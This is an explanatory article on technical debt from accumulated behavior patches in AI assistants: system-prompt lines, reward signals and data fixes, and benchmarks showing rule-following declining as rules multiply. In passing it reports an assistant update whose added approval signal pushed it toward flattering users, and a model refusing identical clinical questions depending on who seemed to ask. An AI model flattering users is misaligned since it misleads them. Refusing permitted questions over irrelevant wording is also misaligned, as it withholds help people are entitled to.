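# Technical Debt in Accumulated AI Behavior Patches

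## Technical debt and behavior patches

Technical debt is the extra time or risk that a quick solution adds to later changes. Programmers have used the metaphor since 1992 for code that works now but will be hard to build on. Machine-learning engineers have used it since 2014 for systems that learn part of their behavior from data, which include AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When an assistant misbehaves, its developer often adds a behavior patch, which corrects that particular failure. The patch may be a sentence in the assistant's standing instructions, a batch of training examples, or a new score for training to increase. As patches accumulate, they may together create further problems, as quick fixes do in ordinary software.

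### Principal and interest

Ward Cunningham came up with the technical debt metaphor to explain to his boss why his team, which was building a program to manage portfolios of short-term securities, kept rewriting code that already worked. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development as long as it is promptly repaid with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and if the debt is never repaid, the interest can bring a whole organization to a stop.

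Some readers took this as permission to write sloppy code and tidy it later. Cunningham rejected that reading in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video. He meant that a team could learn sooner by releasing a program that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, seeing what happens, and then reorganizing the program as though the team had understood the problem all along. The team can repay the debt only if the original code is clean enough to show what the programmers were thinking.

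Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the example of a programmer who needs six days to add a feature to a confusing program but would need only four if the program were tidy. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days needed to tidy the program are the principal. Cleaning up first takes longer for one feature (nine days instead of six) but saves time over three (seventeen days instead of eighteen). In general, if each change takes *i* extra days and the cleanup takes *P* days, cleaning up first saves time once the number of changes *n* is large enough that *n* × *i* > *P*. Fowler concedes that nobody can measure these quantities well. He also points out that, unlike bank interest, which builds up over time, the extra work arises only when someone has to change the code, so an ugly module that nobody touches can stay.

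*Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a workshop manifesto, uses a broader notion of interest that includes new defects and lost quality as well as slower work. It also lists good reasons to take on debt deliberately, such as a contractual deadline, a chance to reach a market before rivals, or more valuable work to do than repayment. It warns against calling everything bad in a project technical debt, since a flaw that incurs no interest does not qualify. By that standard, a narrow or inelegant behavior patch is debt only if keeping it slows later work, causes defects or lowers quality.

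### How developers set an assistant's behavior

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a piece of writing but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by shaping how it behaves.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, describes the training process. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely.

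Many developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs or rankings of answers to the same question. They can use a separate reward model to turn human rankings into scores for reinforcement learning, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. Direct preference optimization, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as a usual step after supervised fine-tuning, skips the reward model and directly raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

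The ratings in reinforcement learning come from several reward signals at once. One may track correctness, another safety, another whether users like the answer, and the developer gives each a weight. In the simplest arrangement the total score of an answer *y* is

$$R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + \dots + w_k r_k(y)$$

where each *r* is a signal and each *w* its weight. Training follows the total, so an old signal can lose its effect without anybody touching it. Take some invented numbers. A main signal with weight 1 gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so frankness wins. Now the developer adds a signal for user approval, with weight 0.6, which gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The totals become 1.10 and 1.14, and training starts to favor flattery.

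Large developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as an interface rather than an implementation. The specification is written mainly for people and usually runs up to three months ahead of what the models do, so editing it doesn't change a model until someone trains the model to follow the edit. Anthropic ties its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, more closely to training. Its model, Claude, uses the constitution to produce example conversations, suitable responses and rankings of responses, which Anthropic can then use to train later versions.

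Unlike the methods described above, the system prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use it to supply current facts, such as which products exist, and to encourage certain behaviors.

### Where a patch can go

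A behavior patch is a change that a developer makes to a model's prompt, training data, reward signals or written specification to stop a particular observed failure, such as forbidding the model to use three specific words. A filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it can serve the same purpose. Training a model to be more helpful in general is not a patch, though the boundary is somewhat unclear.

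Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, found such a ban. The prompt for this Anthropic model has a new line against using "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls the line a hot fix and guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed a long new section in the same prompt against reproducing lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

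Developers can end up patching one failure in several places. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool's prompt. The instruction appeared there twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

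The places where a developer can put a patch differ in how fast it takes effect, how widely it applies, how easily a person can read it and how easily the developer can undo it.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Legibility | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation in the apps that use the prompt | High: plain sentences, though outsiders see only what the developer publishes | Easy to delete; harder to know what else depended on the line |
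| Example data | Slow: needs a training run | Every product that runs the new model, possibly in situations nobody intended | Medium: staff can read each example but not its effect on the model | Hard: retrain, or restore an older model |
| Preference data | Slow: needs a training run | As for example data | Lower: the data show which answer won, seldom why | Hard, as for example data |
| Reward signal | Slow: needs a training run | Any behavior that happens to move the score | Low: a score and a weight | Hard: removing the signal ends the pressure but leaves what the model has learned |
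| Output filter | Fast, once the filter exists | Only products that pass their output through it | Varies: high for a word list, low for a trained classifier | Easy, but the failure underneath returns |
| Specification | Fast to edit, slow to take effect | Potentially every later model | High: reasoned prose, often public | Easy to edit; behavior already trained in stays until retraining |

The flattery episode gives a rough idea of how quickly behavior can be changed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday in April 2025, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Restoring an old model is the quick way to reverse something learned in training, but it is crude because it also removes everything else in the update, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data.

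A prompt edit is quicker but does not reach every use of the model. Anthropic notes that updates to its apps' prompts do not apply to the API, the programming interface other companies use to build on Claude. A published prompt also may not include every instruction the model receives. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations and got a detailed account of rules that are not in the published prompt. The model attributed them to separate blocks of text that the app adds for particular features.

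OpenAI's Sunday-night edit looks like debt worth taking on, because it reduced the harm a day or two earlier than a sounder fix could have. For this kind of patch, the principal is the work of training the behavior properly so that the line can be removed, and the interest is whatever problems the line causes while it stays. Unlike Fowler's ugly module, the line is always in use, because the model processes it in every conversation.

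### Debt in learned systems

Engineers at Google applied Cunningham's metaphor to machine learning in two papers: the workshop paper *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014) and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They observed that teams can build and launch a learned system quickly and cheaply, then find it hard and expensive to maintain. Such a system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from how its parts interact. Because these additional problems lie in the interactions, the usual remedies, such as tidying code or improving the tests of single components, do not fix them.

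The paper traces the problem to engineers using machine learning exactly where they cannot write the desired behavior as explicit logic. Ordinary software stays manageable because programmers can separate its components and state what each must do. Machine learning weakens that separation because a component's behavior also depends on outside data.

Sculley and colleagues wrote about prediction systems, such as those that decide whether to show an advertisement or whether an email is spam. They did not write about conversational assistants, so the counterparts that follow are analogies, and each needs testing against evidence.

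The most general category in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" is entanglement. If the typical values of one of a model's inputs change, the model may come to use all the other inputs differently. Adding or removing an input, changing a learning setting, or changing how data is selected can have the same effect. The paper calls this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. Behavior patches can interact in a similar way when a new reward signal weakens an old one. OpenAI believes something close to this happened in April 2025, when several changes, including a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, together weakened the primary signal that had held flattery in check.

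A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and takes a shortcut by training a second model to make small corrections to the first one's output. Suppose the original model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes in one city, and the second learns to subtract ten. If somebody then fixes the original, every estimate for that city will be ten minutes too short. With further corrections on top, the team can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend either giving the original model the inputs it needs to tell the cases apart or building a separate model. A system-prompt line that compensates for a trained habit is a correction of this kind, and it may overcorrect once a later training run weakens the habit.

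Other systems may also use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers and warn that they make any change to the model risky, even an improvement. An assistant's undeclared consumers are the businesses whose software or saved instructions rely on its current behavior. A patch that changes this behavior can break the software or instructions.

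Underused inputs add little to a model's accuracy but leave it exposed. The paper's example is a shop that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, feeds both the old and the new numbers to its model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. Inputs like this get into a system in four ways, and each has a likeness among patches:

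- A legacy input was useful once, until newer inputs made it redundant. OpenAI's specification had a rule of this sort, which advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations; OpenAI says that current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning.
- Bundled inputs enter together because the group as a whole did well in a test. A block of prompt rules that a developer adds after one incident, and tests only as a block, may likewise contain several that do nothing.
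- Some inputs bring a tiny gain that does not justify the complexity. The equivalent is a rule against a very rare failure that the model must nevertheless read in every conversation.
- With correlated inputs, the model may credit one for what another causes. A developer who ships a prompt rule and a new training run in the same week can make the same mistake about which of them stopped the failure.

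Sculley and colleagues would find such inputs by regularly leaving each one out and measuring the difference.

Dead code paths are left over from old experiments. The easiest way to try an alternative is often to add a branch to the production code that runs only under some condition. Each branch takes little work to add, but together they make thorough testing impractical. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. As a warning, the paper cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind. The equivalent among behavior patches is a dead instruction, one that no longer serves a purpose but is still in the prompt or can still be switched back on.

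Configuration debt builds up in the settings around a model, such as which inputs it uses, which dates have sound data, and which options are incompatible. In a mature system, these settings can run to more lines than the code, and any line can contain a mistake. Engineers tend to treat them as an afterthought, so the paper recommends giving them the same review as code. An assistant's configuration is its reward weights and its system prompt, where exceptions accumulate in much the same way. In the Fable 5.1 prompt that Breunig examined, one entry on financial details had grown to specify that salaries and savings balances count but rent payments and savings goals do not.

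### Evidence for the analogy

A prediction system takes mostly numbers as input, and a click or a spam report eventually shows whether it was right. Patches in a prompt are written as sentences. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, thinks this makes their debt worse, because prompts look self-documenting but are not. It could also make the debt lighter, since anyone can read a rule and a capable model may work out when it applies. Dingler treats "prompt debt" as a form of the hidden debt that Sculley and colleagues described, and counts among its signs prompts without owners or tests and stock phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. Dingler argues that most prompt debt goes unnoticed, because a team that never specified what a prompt should do, and never tests it, gets no signal when something breaks.

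The debt that researchers have counted is the kind that programmers admit to in code comments, such as "TODO: fix this properly". In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) searched 93,142 Python files, nearly all of which call language models or frameworks for them, and detected 6,042 such comments. They sorted 998 of these by hand. Prompt problems were the largest category specific to language models, with 66 comments (6.61% of the sample), ahead of model settings (45) and the frameworks that connect models to other software (43). All five model-specific categories together account for 181 comments, less than a fifth of the sample.

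*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects built around language models with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. Programmers admitted debt in 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects, close to the 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects. More than a fifth of the debt that the researchers could classify belonged to three types missing from earlier lists, the most common being dependence on a particular model. The counts are rough because the automatic detector wrongly flags many comments as debt; 166 of the 377 comments that the researchers checked by hand were not debt.

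Both studies make it plausible that software built around language models accumulates technical debt much as older machine learning systems do, some of it in prompts. But they count comments in code, most of it written by people building on a model that someone else trained. They provide little evidence about whether the patches inside an assistant become entangled, cascade or stop having any effect. A researcher can find that out only by adding and removing patches and measuring what the model does.

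## Why patches are added quickly and seldom removed

A developer can add a line to a system prompt in minutes and see right away whether it stops the reported failure. To delete the line later, someone has to show that the failure will not come back. That takes much longer, and users notice nothing if the removal goes well.

### From a complaint to a sentence

Drew Breunig, who runs an AI company, gave an invented example in a talk that the technology publisher O'Reilly wrote up. A team asks a model to sort customer-support tickets into billing, technical, account, refunds or other. The first prompt takes ten seconds to write. A few weeks later, the prompt also has a line in capitals saying that refund requests are not billing, a second line making the same point in different words, and a closing plea not to make this common mistake.

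A developer probably adds a line like the first of those after someone reports a refund request filed under billing. Retraining the model would be slow, if the team can do it at all, so the developer writes a sentence in the prompt, reruns the ticket, gets the right category and releases the new prompt. But one right answer is weak evidence that the sentence worked, because a model that misfiles one refund request in five would get this ticket right four times out of five without it. When someone reports the same problem again, the developer cannot tell whether the sentence helps a little or does nothing, and the easiest response is to keep it and add a firmer one.

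Large developers also patch system prompts to address much more serious failures. When Anthropic tested its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. The company says updates to the Claude apps' system prompt largely dealt with this. The prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1, has a new line against telling people that self-harm works or helps, even when they say so themselves. Breunig assumes Anthropic also trains the model on this, and sees the line as an added safeguard against the model's trained habit of pleasing people.

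Patches like OpenAI's emergency edit during the flattery episode are reasonable when developers add them, and developers can always plan to fix the training later.

### What it takes to delete a line

Suppose the failure was rare. To be 95% confident that it would happen in fewer than a fraction *p* of conversations without the line, the team has to delete the line, run *n* randomly chosen conversations and see no failure in any of them, where

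$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a line was added to prevent a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, testing whether it can be removed takes about 30,000 conversations, and a person or another model has to check every answer. The developer who added the line needed only one conversation. A team that saved the conversations that triggered the failure can rerun those instead and needs far fewer, but only if it knows what the line was for.

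Often nobody wrote down why a patch was added. *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026), by the software company nilenso, examines strange lines in the prompts of coding agents (assistants that write and edit code by running programs) and guesses at the reasons for them. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a rule at the top of its prompt against making up web addresses unless they help with programming. The rule may date from before the agent could search the web, or the model may still invent links. The prompt for Cursor, another coding agent, tells it to call code changes "edits" and not "patches", perhaps because it kept mentioning its editing tool, apply_patch, in conversation.

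Cursor's prompt also requires verbose code, even if the agent has been told to be brief with the user. nilenso suspects this instruction was added because the model had been applying the request for brevity to its code as well. If so, a developer who removed the brevity instruction could probably remove this one too, but a newcomer couldn't learn that from the prompt.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which make people suspect that somebody once did something very stupid. An instruction in a prompt may likewise point to a model's past misbehavior, but it doesn't show whether the current model would still misbehave without it.

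Incentives also favor adding patches over removing them. A developer who adds a line can tell the customer who complained that something was done. Deleting a line only makes the prompt slightly shorter, and the developer gets blamed if the failure returns. Breunig told O'Reilly that when he opens a colleague's prompt, the rules look random and the reasons for them are missing, but he doesn't want to touch it because it works.

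### Repetition and rising severity

Breunig's essay *The Problem is Prompt Debt* (June 2026) describes how such a prompt changes over time. Users report errors, and the developer adds guidance. If a behavior persists, the developer repeats the instruction in stronger words. Before long, a quick fix for one failure undoes an earlier instruction, one-line fixes stop working, and each change takes longer than the last. He also thinks these fixes tie an application to one model version. Some teams split the prompt into segments that their software assembles for each request, but the segments then accumulate their own conditions.

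Developers repeat some instructions because they go against what the model learned in training, a problem Breunig (2025) calls "fighting the weights". One instruction may be enough when training hasn't pushed the model either way, but if post-training has taught it to explain itself and offer further help, a single instruction to leave these out often fails. Breunig suggests a longer prompt as one remedy, since enough text can outweigh the training. If that works, it also gives developers a reason to keep adding to their prompts.

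Developers of rival products try to correct the same habits. *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (2026), by the company nilenso with Breunig, compares the prompts of several coding agents. It finds many rules against needless code comments and many for making tool calls (requests to run a program, such as a file search) in parallel. According to O'Reilly, the wording in these prompts escalates from "IMPORTANT" through "CRITICAL" and "MANDATORY" to a threatened penalty of $100 million.

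Breunig's essay counts repeated rules in three products. The counts measure rather different things:

| Text | Breunig's count | What recurs | How outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message that ChatGPT's software added after making an image | 8 | Short commands: three to end the turn, two to say or show nothing, and one each against summarizing, asking a follow-up question and doing anything else | Users could see it in their browser's web inspector |
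| Claude Code's system prompt | 7 | A sentence permitting several tool calls in one response | Unpublished; outsiders extract it from the program |
| Claude Fable 5's system prompt | 6 | A copyright rule, under six headings | Leaked copy |

Breunig's figure for Claude Code needs correcting. He writes that the prompt contains seven instructions to return several tool calls at once, but his source, nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026), counts seven copies of a sentence saying that the model *can* do so. The prompt also contains ten actual instructions to make parallel calls: one appears four times, another twice, a third in three different versions, and a fourth, to make as many parallel calls as possible, once. The prompt is therefore more repetitive than Breunig's essay suggests.

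For Fable, O'Reilly finds at least seven variants of the rule limiting direct quotation to 15 words, while Breunig finds six, probably because they define a restatement differently. The headings Breunig lists become more urgent, from "search_instructions" through "mandatory_copyright_requirements" and "hard_limits" to "critical_reminders". Readers cannot check any of this against the prompts Anthropic publishes because, as Willison points out, Anthropic leaves out the web search blocks and Claude Code's entire prompt.

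These counts show how much developers have had to repeat instructions, but not that the repetition does harm. Claude Code's sentence appears inside the instructions for nearly every tool, where a reminder may be useful, and nilenso did not measure how often the agents make parallel calls.

Breunig's claim that new fixes undo old ones has only indirect support. In one study he cites, Claude Opus refused a clinical question all ten times when it seemed to come from a patient and answered it all ten times when it seemed to come from a physician, though the facts were identical. In another, by Li, Chen and Saphra, mentioning a favorite football team changed how often a model refused sensitive requests. Both studies show that a model can react strongly to wording that shouldn't matter, but they varied what the user said. Neither study added a rule to a system prompt and checked whether the model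 still followed the old rules.

### The precedent of XCON

Developers of expert systems ran into a similar slowdown in the 1980s. An expert system makes decisions by applying if–then rules that engineers write after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fit together.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still worked satisfactorily, but engineers were finding it harder and harder to change, so Digital was reducing the technical debt by rewriting the system in a new rule language called RIME.

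XCON supports Breunig's point about speed, that a large set of rules can keep working while each change to it takes longer. It isn't an example of rules that nobody dared to touch, because Digital kept releasing new hardware and its engineers would have had to revise many of the rules however tidy the program was. Prompts are far smaller than XCON, but in one respect they are harder to maintain. An XCON rule applied exactly when its conditions were met, so an engineer could trace a wrong result to the rules that produced it, whereas a developer can find out what a line in a prompt does only by experiment.

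### Admitted and silent debt

Nobody has comparable figures for prompts. The closest are from Aljohani and Do's count of code comments, which covers only the debt that programmers admit to. They took Python files from 37,944 GitHub repositories, using a dataset that other researchers had compiled in January 2024. After cleaning, 340,840 comments remained, and programmers admitted debt in 1.77% of them. Two people independently sorted the sample of 998 and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

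The paper's examples of the 66 comments about prompts mostly describe unfinished work rather than accumulated corrective rules. They include a city name typed directly into a prompt that should fill it in automatically, and a prompt that has become too long.

The study's most prominent number, 54.49%, is the share of debt comments found in files that use OpenAI's software and none of the other libraries in the study. It can easily be misread as the share of debt that prompts cause. Those files also contain 57.9% of all the comments, so debt comments are slightly less common in them than average (1.67% of comments against 1.77%). The study also finds that prompts made up of instructions are the most prone to debt. They account for 38.60% of the prompts with a debt comment attached, but the paper does not compare this with how common such prompts are in general, so this finding is uncertain.

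A single snapshot also can't show how long prompt debt lasts. Aljohani and Do cite earlier research on ordinary software in which comments admitting debt stayed in the code for 18 to 172 days on average.

In a position paper with no new measurements, Dingler argues that the cost of testing leads to "silent" debt, which nobody notices. A developer can reword a prompt, try it on a few inputs and get an answer within seconds at almost no cost. A proper test costs money every time, and the bill grows with the number of test inputs, the number of answers sampled for each (since the model may answer differently each time) and the number of model calls behind each answer. A hypothetical test with 500 inputs, five samples per input and four calls per sample takes 10,000 calls. Programmers came to test ordinary code on every change because those tests cost next to nothing to run. With prompts, the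 team sees a recurring bill but not the failures it would have avoided, so it doesn't build the tests and finds out about its debt from incidents.

One of Dingler's examples is Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, an unreviewed change to its system prompt put politically charged material into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI then promised to publish its prompts and make review of changes mandatory. The case shows how easily one edit can reach users, though a review might have caught it without expensive tests.

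The cost argument is more convincing for small teams than for the companies that train the models, which do run large evaluations. Anthropic's evaluations turned up the regressions on self-harm. If most debt is silent, Dingler would expect a low count of admitted debt, but the count would also be low if there were little debt to admit. Telling the two apart requires testing prompts that nobody has complained about. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources, 73 of them informal ones such as blogs, on the debt that arises when programmers work with language models. It lists prompt debt as an emerging category but finds no standard benchmark or measure for the debt that these models bring.

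An interview study by Liang and colleagues, which Dingler cites, suggests that reading a prompt carefully is no substitute for testing it. Of the twenty professional developers they interviewed, even those who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict how a model would behave.

### When lines do come out

Developers do remove lines, often many at once, when a new model arrives. They have to test the prompt against the new model anyway, so they can check all the old lines in the same round of testing. Breunig told O'Reilly that Claude Code's prompt gets shorter after each model release and then grows again. He thinks Anthropic first patches unreliable behavior in the prompt and then trains the fix into the next model.

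Some of the cuts are large. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that Claude Code uses a much shorter prompt for Anthropic's strongest models. The prompt for Opus 4.8 went from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature off. According to nilenso, OpenAI replaced a set of forceful rules about parallel tool calls in its coding agent, Codex, with a single line when it released version 5.2 of its model. Claude Code's line against excessive praise, which had never worked well, seems to have disappeared with the whole section on tone when Opus 4.6 came out.

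Some of the deletions in Fable 5.1's prompt are easy to explain and others are hard. The old prompt specified how many searches to make for each type of question, from one for a single fact up to ten for deeper research. The new instruction is to make as many as a good answer needs. Breunig suggests that the model may have been taking the numbers too literally, or that Anthropic had trained it to judge for itself. Anthropic also dropped a passage meant to keep users from becoming dependent on Claude. Under that passage, Claude was not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking. Breunig offers a possible innocent reason, that the passage made conversations end too abruptly, and a possible commercial one, that people were using Claude less.

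## How each added rule lowers the chance that all are followed

A prompt can get worse as it grows even if none of its rules contradict each other. A longer list gives the model more chances to break at least one rule, and each new rule can also make the model less reliable at following the old ones. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with rules that a program can check, such as word limits.

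### Multiplying the rates

Suppose a prompt contains *k* rules and the model follows rule *i* in a fraction *p*ᵢ of its answers. If breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that an answer follows all of them is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

which is *p* to the power *k* when every rule has the same rate *p*. At 99% per rule, an answer follows all 40 rules about 67% of the time and all 50 about 60% of the time.

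The chance that an answer follows every rule also depends on whether failures happen together. If each of 40 rules is followed in 99% of answers, that chance can be anywhere from 60% to 99%. It is 99% when the same one answer in a hundred breaks all 40 rules, and 60% when every failure falls in a different answer. Independent failures give a result near the bottom of that range.

This arithmetic does not show that adding a rule was a mistake. If users already wanted the behavior, some answers lacked it before the rule was written, and the rule probably makes that less common. Answers follow the older rules less often only if the new rules interfere with them. Suppose ten new rules reduce how often each of the original 40 is followed from 99% to 98.5%. Nobody would notice a half-point drop for a single rule, but the share of answers that follow all 40 would fall from 67% to 55%.

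*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects. Ten models did the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules attached, such as a length limit or a ban on commas, and a program checked the answers. GPT-4o followed all ten rules in 21% of its answers. In the same experiment, it followed a rule 94% of the time when the rule was alone and 85% when there were ten (Kutomanov, 2026, *Instruction Capacity*). At 94% per rule, it would have followed all ten about 54% of the time. At 85%, it would have done so 20% of the time, close to the measured 21%. So the drop from 94% to 85% accounts for the loss of about 60% of the answers that would otherwise have followed all ten rules.

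The same researchers also tested rules about programming style, and one result shows how compatible rules can interfere with each other. When the only rule was to keep every line under 80 characters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With five other style rules in the prompt, the rates fell to 2% and 20%. Two of the other rules asked for a license notice and a written description of each function, which may have produced the long lines. A programmer could satisfy all six rules by breaking those lines. The programs still worked about as often as before.

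### Up to twelve compatible rules

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of rule, with one to twelve rules per prompt. A typical prompt might ask for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program made all 369,753 checks.

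Averaged over the models, the success rate per rule with *k* rules in the prompt was

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

On average, models followed a single rule 72% of the time, and each added rule lowered that rate by 7.8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve rules to within 0.2 percentage points. With eight rules, the models followed any given rule 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, first got fewer than half of its answers fully correct at seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

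These two figures don't fit the simple formula, because 41% to the eighth power is only 0.08%, about one seventieth of 5.7%. Part of the reason is that the 41% averages strong models with weak ones. For example, if one model follows each rule 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%. The stronger model follows all eight rules in 17% of its answers and the weaker one practically never does, so their average for following all eight is 8.4%. Vasileva's models ranged from 12% to 80% per rule at this length. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

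Most of the remaining gap probably comes from answers that fail as a whole. The models had to mark their final answer with tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program also graded Gemini's reasoning, which broke many rules at once. When Gemini did use the tags, it tended to follow every rule. Its success rate over the whole benchmark was therefore almost the same for single rules (42%) as for complete prompts (39%). GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also refused to answer about half of the prompts they failed.

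Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between the failures of two rules was 0.067 (0 means no connection, and 1 means they always fail together). This describes a typical model fairly, but Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of rules, so a few models whose answers fail as a whole hardly affect the figure. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a model that writes one sentence too many breaks both a rule about the number of sentences and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

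The low correlation was also measured only on rules that a model can follow at the same time. Vasileva's software removed impossible combinations before testing, rejecting about 32% of random sets of four rules and 98% of random sets of twelve. Nobody screens the patches in a system prompt this way, so the result doesn't extend to patches that contradict each other. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) studied prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important reason compliance declined as more were added.

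Adding other rules lowers compliance much more for some kinds of rule than for others. The models obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all prompts. For a rule requiring an exact number of sentences, the rate fell from 100% to 54%. In general, the rates fell fastest for rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer. By this measure, the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" in Fable 5.1's prompt is among the kinds of patch less affected by other rules.

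Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Letting it check and revise its answer or giving it five attempts raised the number of rules it could handle by one or two at most. The extra attempts helped less than expected because a model that failed once tended to fail again in the same way. Raising the output length limit did more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from three rules to five. Some of the low scores therefore reflect the benchmark's length limit, which a model can use up on reasoning before it finishes its answer.

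### Longer lists

System prompts often contain far more than twelve instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time, including a word-count range, a fixed closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of answers that followed every rule.

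| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model produced a perfect answer. Eliav's abstract gives the rate of perfect answers as zero for every model by 80 rules, but two models were slightly above zero.

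Multiplying the chances of following each rule accounts for only a small part of this drop. If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's result with ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of its answers, not 24%. The 24% result implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule. The added rules each concern a single word, so they should be easier on average than the five fixed ones, although all the required words have to fit into the same essay.

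Changing the format or location of the rules did not solve the problem. Eliav wrote the rules as a markdown list, plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. For most models, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed how often each rule was followed more than the format did, but not in a consistent direction. With 160 rules, the move raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A developer who rearranges a prompt based on another model's results may therefore make the model follow the rules less often.

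Newer models can follow very long lists if the rules are easy enough. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of them, and models tended to favor instructions near the start of the list. A speaker at a 2026 conference was still citing this research for the claim that models struggle with more than 150 to 200 instructions.

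That limit is out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

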